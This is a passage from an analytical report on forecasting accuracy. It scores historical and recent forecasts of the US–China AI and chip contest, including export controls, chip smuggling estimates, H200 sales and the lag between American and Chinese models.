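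The board can reasonably reply that it forecast what would happen without immediate action, and the US government did act. It helped fund Sematech, a manufacturing consortium much like the one the board had proposed, and signed trade agreements with Japan that set minimum prices for Japanese chips and were meant to increase foreign chips' share of the Japanese market. Time magazine suggested that the turning point may have been a 1985 American complaint against Japanese dumping, which led to the first agreement. These measures probably helped, but they are unlikely to explain most of the recovery, because it came largely in products other than the memory chips at the centre of the board's warning.

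Like the DRAM figures, ratios of American to Chinese compute can be accurate and still mislead if the most valuable kind of computing changes. The American lead is already smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic.

### How much to make of famous failures

These cases are famous partly because the forecasts failed, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasts fail. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts turn out badly wrong, and historians are ten times as likely to write about those as about the other 70. Then 300 of every 370 accounts, or 81 percent, will be about failures, even though only 30 percent of the forecasts failed.

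Each of the four cases also includes accurate forecasts that few people remember. The September 1961 estimate was right about Soviet launchers in 1963 and confirmed what the agencies already believed about Soviet medium-range missiles. McCarthy was right about the Fifth Generation. To find out how accurate forecasts usually are, researchers have to collect them before anyone knows the outcome.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did only slightly better than if they had given each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts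 who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, briefly trained some of them, and combined their forecasts. Each year it grouped the best 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

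Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and the end of 2028 is about 750 days away. Good evidence shows that forecasters have skill over shorter periods but little at five years, and their accuracy at two years lies somewhere between.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched Foretell, which later became INFER, in 2020 to apply crowd forecasting to technology policy, including rivalry with China. Foretell broke broad scenarios into measurable questions on topics such as trade and visas, which makes the parts of a scenario easier to score. But a crowd can answer every question well and still be wrong about what the answers mean together, as the Defense Science Board was about DRAM.

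Forecasts of technology itself have been more accurate in some fields than in others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by 2000. Richard Albright scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, compared with about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. He thought steady trends, such as the falling cost of computing, made progress in those fields easier to foresee.

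### Forecasts of AI progress, and AI as a forecaster

Forecasters have made large errors about AI even when trends were steady. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well the best model would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected a score of about 13 percent, but the best model scored 50 percent.

Superforecasters made the same kind of mistake when they underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI and other risks and tried to change each other's minds. When the institute checked the early results in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given a 9 percent chance to the progress AI made on the MATH benchmark, and AI experts had given it 21 percent. AI systems reached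 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The same participants expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but AI researchers have also had to revise their forecasts sharply. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who as a group saw an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

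AI systems are now good forecasters too. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives people and language models the same questions about future events. It grades them with an adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

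AI models can answer thousands of questions and update every day, which helps most when the relevant facts are public and change often. They have less of an advantage on a question like the missile gap, where the decisive fact was a secret Soviet decision. Averaging forecasts from many copies of one model doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake.

### What accuracy to expect at two years

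American inputs should be the easiest to forecast, because companies report their spending and analysts can watch data centres being built. But American capital spending exceeded year-ahead forecasts by at least 25 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Two 25 percent errors in a row would leave spending 56 percent above a two-year forecast (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56). A slump would make the forecast too high instead. A good forecast of American compute at the end of 2028 could easily be wrong by a quarter to a half.

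Chinese inputs are less certain because even China's current compute is uncertain. The top of ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for it is 2.7 times the bottom. A forecast for 2028 that turned out to be within a factor of two would be respectable.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in two years need wide ranges, with extra room for fast progress. The lag between American and Chinese models may be easier to predict than how capable either country's models will be, because if forecasters underestimate progress in both countries by the same amount, the errors cancel out. But the lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, so a forecaster whose range for the end of 2028 is only a month or two wide is almost certainly too confident.

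Political forecasts should start from how often similar events have happened, with small adjustments for current news. Two years ahead, good forecasters can probably do somewhat better than that on a specific question, such as whether a trade truce will still be in force. There is little reason to expect the same for a broad claim, such as that the leader in AI will dominate world politics. Before 1961, American intelligence agencies could not reliably forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and any forecast of how those missiles would affect the balance of power would have depended on that number.

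## How forecasts of the US–China AI contest turned out

The best-known American forecasts from 2017 to 2021 were that China would match or overtake the United States in AI within about a decade. After Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, some analysts concluded instead that Chinese language models were years behind. Both views were wrong about models. Since 2025, analysts have forecast compute with specific numbers and dates, and these forecasts have been more accurate about national totals than about where China would get its chips.

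### Forecasts of Chinese leadership, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a CNAS conference in Washington that on the plan's timetable China would catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

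Schmidt was partly restating the plan, which set a more modest goal for 2025 of world-leading results in some technologies and applications. But he told the audience to take the timetable seriously, and he himself guessed that the two countries might be level in about five years.

He didn't say what China would be better at. If he meant the most capable models, he was wrong, since every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American and the best Chinese models were about eight months behind in December 2025. But China led in factory robots by then, so a generous reader could give him partial credit. His forecast for 2030 is still open.

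Schmidt's later statements changed with the news. In May 2024 he said the United States was two or three years ahead of China, and that November he said China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who invests in Chinese AI companies and once ran Google's business in China, was more specific. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he divided AI into four kinds and split the two countries' capability in each out of 100:

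| Kind of AI | Example | US–China in 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Recommending videos | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business | Deciding on loans | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception | Recognising faces | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous | Driving cars | 90–10 | 50–50 |

Nobody can score Lee's percentages because he never defined what they measured. The directions he predicted look reasonable. TikTok's recommendations had won a worldwide audience by 2023, Chinese companies were strong in face recognition, and both countries had driverless taxis carrying paying passengers in a few cities. American companies still led in business software.

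But the United States was well ahead in large language models, the most important AI of 2023, which fitted none of Lee's four kinds. Lee had argued that AI's age of discovery was over and that the advantage would go to the country with more data, more competent engineers and hungrier entrepreneurs. He accepted that another breakthrough as large as deep learning could change this, but he thought such breakthroughs came decades apart. Google researchers had already published one, the transformer design behind modern language models, in June 2017, more than a year before his book came out.

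The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle made a narrower forecast in March 2019. It examined more than two million AI papers and extended the trends in each country's share of the most cited ones. The American share of the top 10 percent had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5 percent. If these trends continued, China would overtake the United States in the most cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.

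The forecast for the top 10 percent of papers was about right. Using a different database, Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier counted 70 percent more Chinese than American papers in that group in 2021. The forecast for the top 1 percent is harder to check. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that 50 of the 100 most cited papers from 2023 were American and 34 were Chinese. But the top 1 percent of that year's roughly 242,000 AI papers would be about 2,400 papers, and the top 100 are a poor guide to the rest.

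Even a correct forecast about papers was not enough to predict which country would build the best models. China had passed the United States in well-cited papers several years earlier, but in 2024 the United States still produced 40 notable models to China's 15.

In March 2021 a US national security commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The trends changed 19 months later, when Washington restricted chip sales to China. The commission had itself urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its forecast therefore has the same problem as the Defense Science Board's warning about Japanese chips, because if China doesn't take the lead by 2031, the commission can say that the United States acted on its advice.

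### Forecasts of a long American lead

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American regulators need not fear losing a race with China, because Chinese language models were years behind. (Ding is the political scientist who thinks adoption matters more than the frontier.)

The estimate had some support at the time. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and it took 26 months, until August 2022, for Tsinghua University's GLM-130B to beat it on many English-language tests. But the lag was already shrinking. The longest lag Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months, so an estimate of two years or more would have been wrong throughout that period.

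DeepSeek's R1 made the mistake obvious in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 79.8 percent on competition mathematics problems, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 percent for o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 just four months earlier and released the full version in December.

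OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, so R1 did not show that the two countries were level. Nvidia still lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and some forecasters then overcorrected. In April RAND's commentary predicted that "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". Alibaba came within three to four months of the frontier in July, but the lag was about eight months by December. If "likely" meant a 70 percent chance, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as a coin toss. The commentary also predicted, correctly, that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute.

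Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to R1 that month with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He judged that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was close to American models seven to ten months older. The lag has stayed roughly in that range since then.

His main forecast was that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. The United States and China would both have such AI if China could get millions of chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

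The forecast in Amodei's essay runs until the end of 2027, but whether China has met its condition of having millions of chips is already in dispute. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count gave China the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, more than half of them smuggled or rented. That is enough if the condition applies to China as a whole, but many companies share those chips, and no single Chinese developer is close to having millions. Amodei's essay doesn't make clear whether the condition applies to the country or to one developer, so people could still dispute the result after 2027.

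Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in spring 2025 that China was "right behind us". That summer Blablová and Rahman forecast that China would not soon leap ahead of the West on compute, and so far they have been right. They also found that Chinese hardware was catching up. For example, Huawei had replaced an older link between its chips, less than a tenth as fast as Nvidia's, with its own design, which reached almost half of Nvidia's speed. But faster links don't make up for Huawei's inability to make enough chips.

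### Shares of compute and the model lag

In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the United States to keep about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027, and China 15 percent. It expected Chinese models to stay three to six months behind through 2028.

The American share of compute was forecast well. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States. China's share is only about 10 percent, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute has risen above the project's forecast of five. Freedom Frequency put the ratio at seven in November 2026 and Parrack at nine.

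The largest surprise was that the rest of the world got 18 percent instead of the forecast 10. Chinese companies rent some of those chips. ChinaTalk includes rented chips in its count and puts China's share at 14 percent, almost exactly the forecast. The accuracy of the project's China forecast therefore depends on whether chips that ByteDance uses in Malaysia count as Chinese.

The lag has been about seven months, slightly longer than forecast, though government testers' estimates for mid-2026 overlap with the forecast range. This part of the forecast will not be resolved until the end of 2028.

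The project also assumed that China would keep smuggling chips about as successfully as before, but smuggling has probably grown since. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimated that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025 was only 660,000 H100 equivalents.

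Part of the evidence comes from public customs records. China records servers by where they were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, so it gains from interest in the subject, though anyone can check the customs figures.

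### How China's H200s got stuck in Hong Kong

In October 2025 Washington was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of its B300 at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, estimated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026 under different policies:

| Policy | American chips that reach China | New US compute ÷ new Chinese compute |
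|---|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | None | 31 |
| Export ban, with smuggling | 4 percent of planned US output | 11 to 12 |
| B30A sales, cautious case | 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4 |
| B30A sales, middle case | 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Sales by all US chip companies | 31 to 45 percent of US chip revenue | 1.6, or China slightly ahead |

The top figure is easy to reproduce. IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, with three-quarters going to buyers in the United States, and Chinese companies to produce 167,000:

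(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 = 31

On 8 December 2025, Washington announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China, a policy that was not in the table. McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China, though it is weaker than the B30A.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

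Nvidia's own forecast was wrong too. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late August the company still expected no data-centre revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Leaving uncertain sales out of guidance is not the same as predicting zero, but even Nvidia clearly could not tell two months ahead what Beijing would allow.

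By 17 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's brief absence. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

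IFP expected Beijing to soon lift or ease its limits on Nvidia imports, because China could not meet its demand for chips without those imports. IFP was right about the shortage, but Beijing kept most of its restrictions, and Chinese companies met part of their demand with smuggled and rented chips.

A rough tally shows which of IFP's scenarios came closest. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes 63 percent of American AI compute and three-quarters of the total stays in the United States, as IFP assumes, American buyers gain about 27 million. On the Chinese side:

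- Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, or 1.32 million with IFP's 50 percent allowance for other Chinese chipmakers.
- At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, the licensed sales come to between 48,000 and 96,000 H200s.
- At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 220,000 smuggled chips. They are worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents if they are H200s and 830,000 if they are B300s.

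China's total is then 1.6 million to 2.2 million, and the ratio is between 12 and 17. The year isn't over and every input is an estimate, but the ratio is much closer to what a ban with smuggling would produce than to what open sales would. Although Washington permitted exports, China has received about as few new American chips as it would have under a ban.

### A good total with the wrong parts

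After the H200 decision, Erich Grunewald, who researches chip exports, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent to be licensed H200s and 25 percent to be Huawei chips. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

IFP counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s, so China's 1.6 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents come to 425,000 to 585,000 B300-equivalents. That range is inside Grunewald's interval but well above his central estimate.

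His forecasts of the components were much less accurate than his forecast of the total. He implied that China would buy about 730,000 licensed H200s, eight to 15 times as many as it seems to have bought. Chinese-made chips supplied well over half of the total, not the quarter he forecast. The total was more accurate partly because he underestimated Chinese production and smuggling, which offset his overestimate of legal imports.

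But he was nearly right about what Washington and Nvidia would do. Between 650,000 and 700,000 H200s either reached mainland China or got stuck in Hong Kong. If Beijing had let them all in, his figure for licensed chips would have been within about 10 percent of the actual number.

Grunewald left rented chips out of his forecast of how many China would acquire, because China doesn't own them. He thought one cluster in Southeast Asia that ByteDance rents from Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, more than three-quarters of that forecast total.

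### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against complacency, saying that China was catching up quickly.

His number was low even then. IFP compared five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from the Commerce Department, banks, journalists and SemiAnalysis, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The lowest equals 200,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. ChinaTalk later counted 650,000 910Cs in China, and Huawei began to ship that chip in quantity only in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused.

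Kessler's forecast was probably wrong by a factor of two or more. It might have been correct if he meant only chips made entirely in China. IFP points out that every Huawei AI chip that analysts had taken apart and described publicly had a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. But Huawei's customers could use the chips regardless of where the parts came from.

### Which way the errors ran

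| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: China level by 2020, better by 2025 | Wrong; 2030 part open |
| September 2018 | Lee: the balance in four kinds of AI by 2023 | Mixed; missed language models |
| March 2019 | Allen Institute: China passes the US in well-cited papers | Right for the top 10 percent; top 1 percent unclear |
| March 2021 | US commission: China could lead within a decade | Open; its condition no longer holds |
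| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: Chinese models years behind | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Amodei: AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Spring 2025 | AI Futures Project: shares of 75 and 15 percent, lag of three to six months | Mixed; right on the US share |
| April 2025 | RAND: China matches US models in 2025 | Wrong |
| June 2025 | Kessler: Huawei makes at most 200,000 chips | Probably wrong |
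| Summer 2025 | Blablová and Rahman: China will not soon leap ahead on compute | Right so far |
| October 2025 | IFP: 2026 ratios under several policies; Beijing's limits short-lived | Mixed; close for a ban with smuggling |
| Early 2026 | Grunewald: 320,000 B300-equivalents, mostly H200s | Mixed; right on the total |
| August 2026 | Nvidia: no data-centre revenue from China | Wrong |

Schmidt's forecast about AI models was too favourable to China, the *Foreign Affairs* article's was too favourable to America, and RAND's was again too favourable to China. A forecast in 2023 that China would stay six to 12 months behind would have been more accurate than all three. The *Foreign Affairs* article followed the release of ChatGPT and RAND's forecast followed that of R1, and each treated a striking new model as the start of a trend.

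Forecasters mostly underestimated chip output from both countries. IFP forecast that Nvidia would produce 16.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, by its own conversion, and Epoch AI's later estimate is about 40 percent higher. For Huawei, IFP forecast 235,000 to 606,000, and Epoch AI's estimate is 45 percent above the top of that range. The two groups convert chips to H100-equivalents differently, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but analysts' forecasts of American capital spending for 2026 were too low by a similar amount.

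IFP's forecasts of both outputs were too low, so the errors partly cancelled in the ratio. Its ratio of 11 to 12 for a ban with smuggling was closer to the result than its figures for Huawei were. This helps anyone who needs only the ratio, but not someone who wants to know how many AI agents China can run.

### Forecasts that a change of policy broke

Three of the six forecasts about chips missed because of policy: IFP's expectation about Beijing's limits, Grunewald's forecast of the mix of chips, and Nvidia's revenue guidance. All three depended on what Beijing would let its companies import. Most American analysts had debated what Washington would allow and tended to assume that China would buy whatever it could get.

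Legal chip sales to China changed direction about six times in the 19 months to November 2026, counting Washington's decisions on the H20 and H200, Beijing's decisions on imports, and Nvidia's halt in shipments. That is about one change every three months, so even a one-year forecast has to account for several.

Rented chips are now going through a similar change. The November rule came too late to affect most forecasts for 2026, but Morrison Foerster says it included changes that people had not generally anticipated and that will greatly affect many industries. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for data centres there, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Forecasts from early 2026 that assumed steady growth in rented compute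 are probably out of date.

Not every error resulted from policy. No government decision caused Schmidt's or RAND's errors about models, and Kessler was probably wrong about an industry that his department regulates.

### Why the score could mislead

Only two of the 11 forecasts that are at least partly due are clearly right (18 percent), but that share depends heavily on how the forecasts are counted and scored. If each of Lee's four kinds of AI counts as a separate forecast, and a correct direction is enough, six of 14 are right (43 percent).

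The early forecasts are also famous because they were alarming. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) scored China at 17 out of 100 on an index of AI potential and the United States at 33. It attracted far less attention than Schmidt's three dates, but it was a better guide to the next few years. If the list included more work like this, analysts of that period would look less prone to overestimating China.

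Vague wording causes a different problem, because somebody has to choose the measure after the result is known. Schmidt's forecast that China would be "better" in 2025 was wrong if judged by frontier models, but a scorer who chose papers, patents or factory robots could have marked it right.

Several results also come from people involved in the forecasts. Saif Khan helped write both the IFP report and one of the main estimates of the compute ratio at the end of 2026. Epoch AI published the forecast by Blablová and Rahman and supplies much of the data for scoring it and the others. There is no sign of distortion, but if these analysts share a mistaken method for counting China's chips, their forecasts and the results would be wrong in the same direction and still appear to match.

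Some of the 13 forecasts depended on the same events, so they are not independent tests. The rise of language models hurt both Schmidt's and Lee's forecasts, and Beijing's decision on the H200 affected three of the others. All the forecasts come from Americans or people who work on American policy, except Lee's, which he published in the United States. Chinese officials and companies must have made their own forecasts of when Huawei would replace Nvidia and when Chinese models would lead. Beijing may have turned away 600,000 H200s partly because it believed those forecasts.
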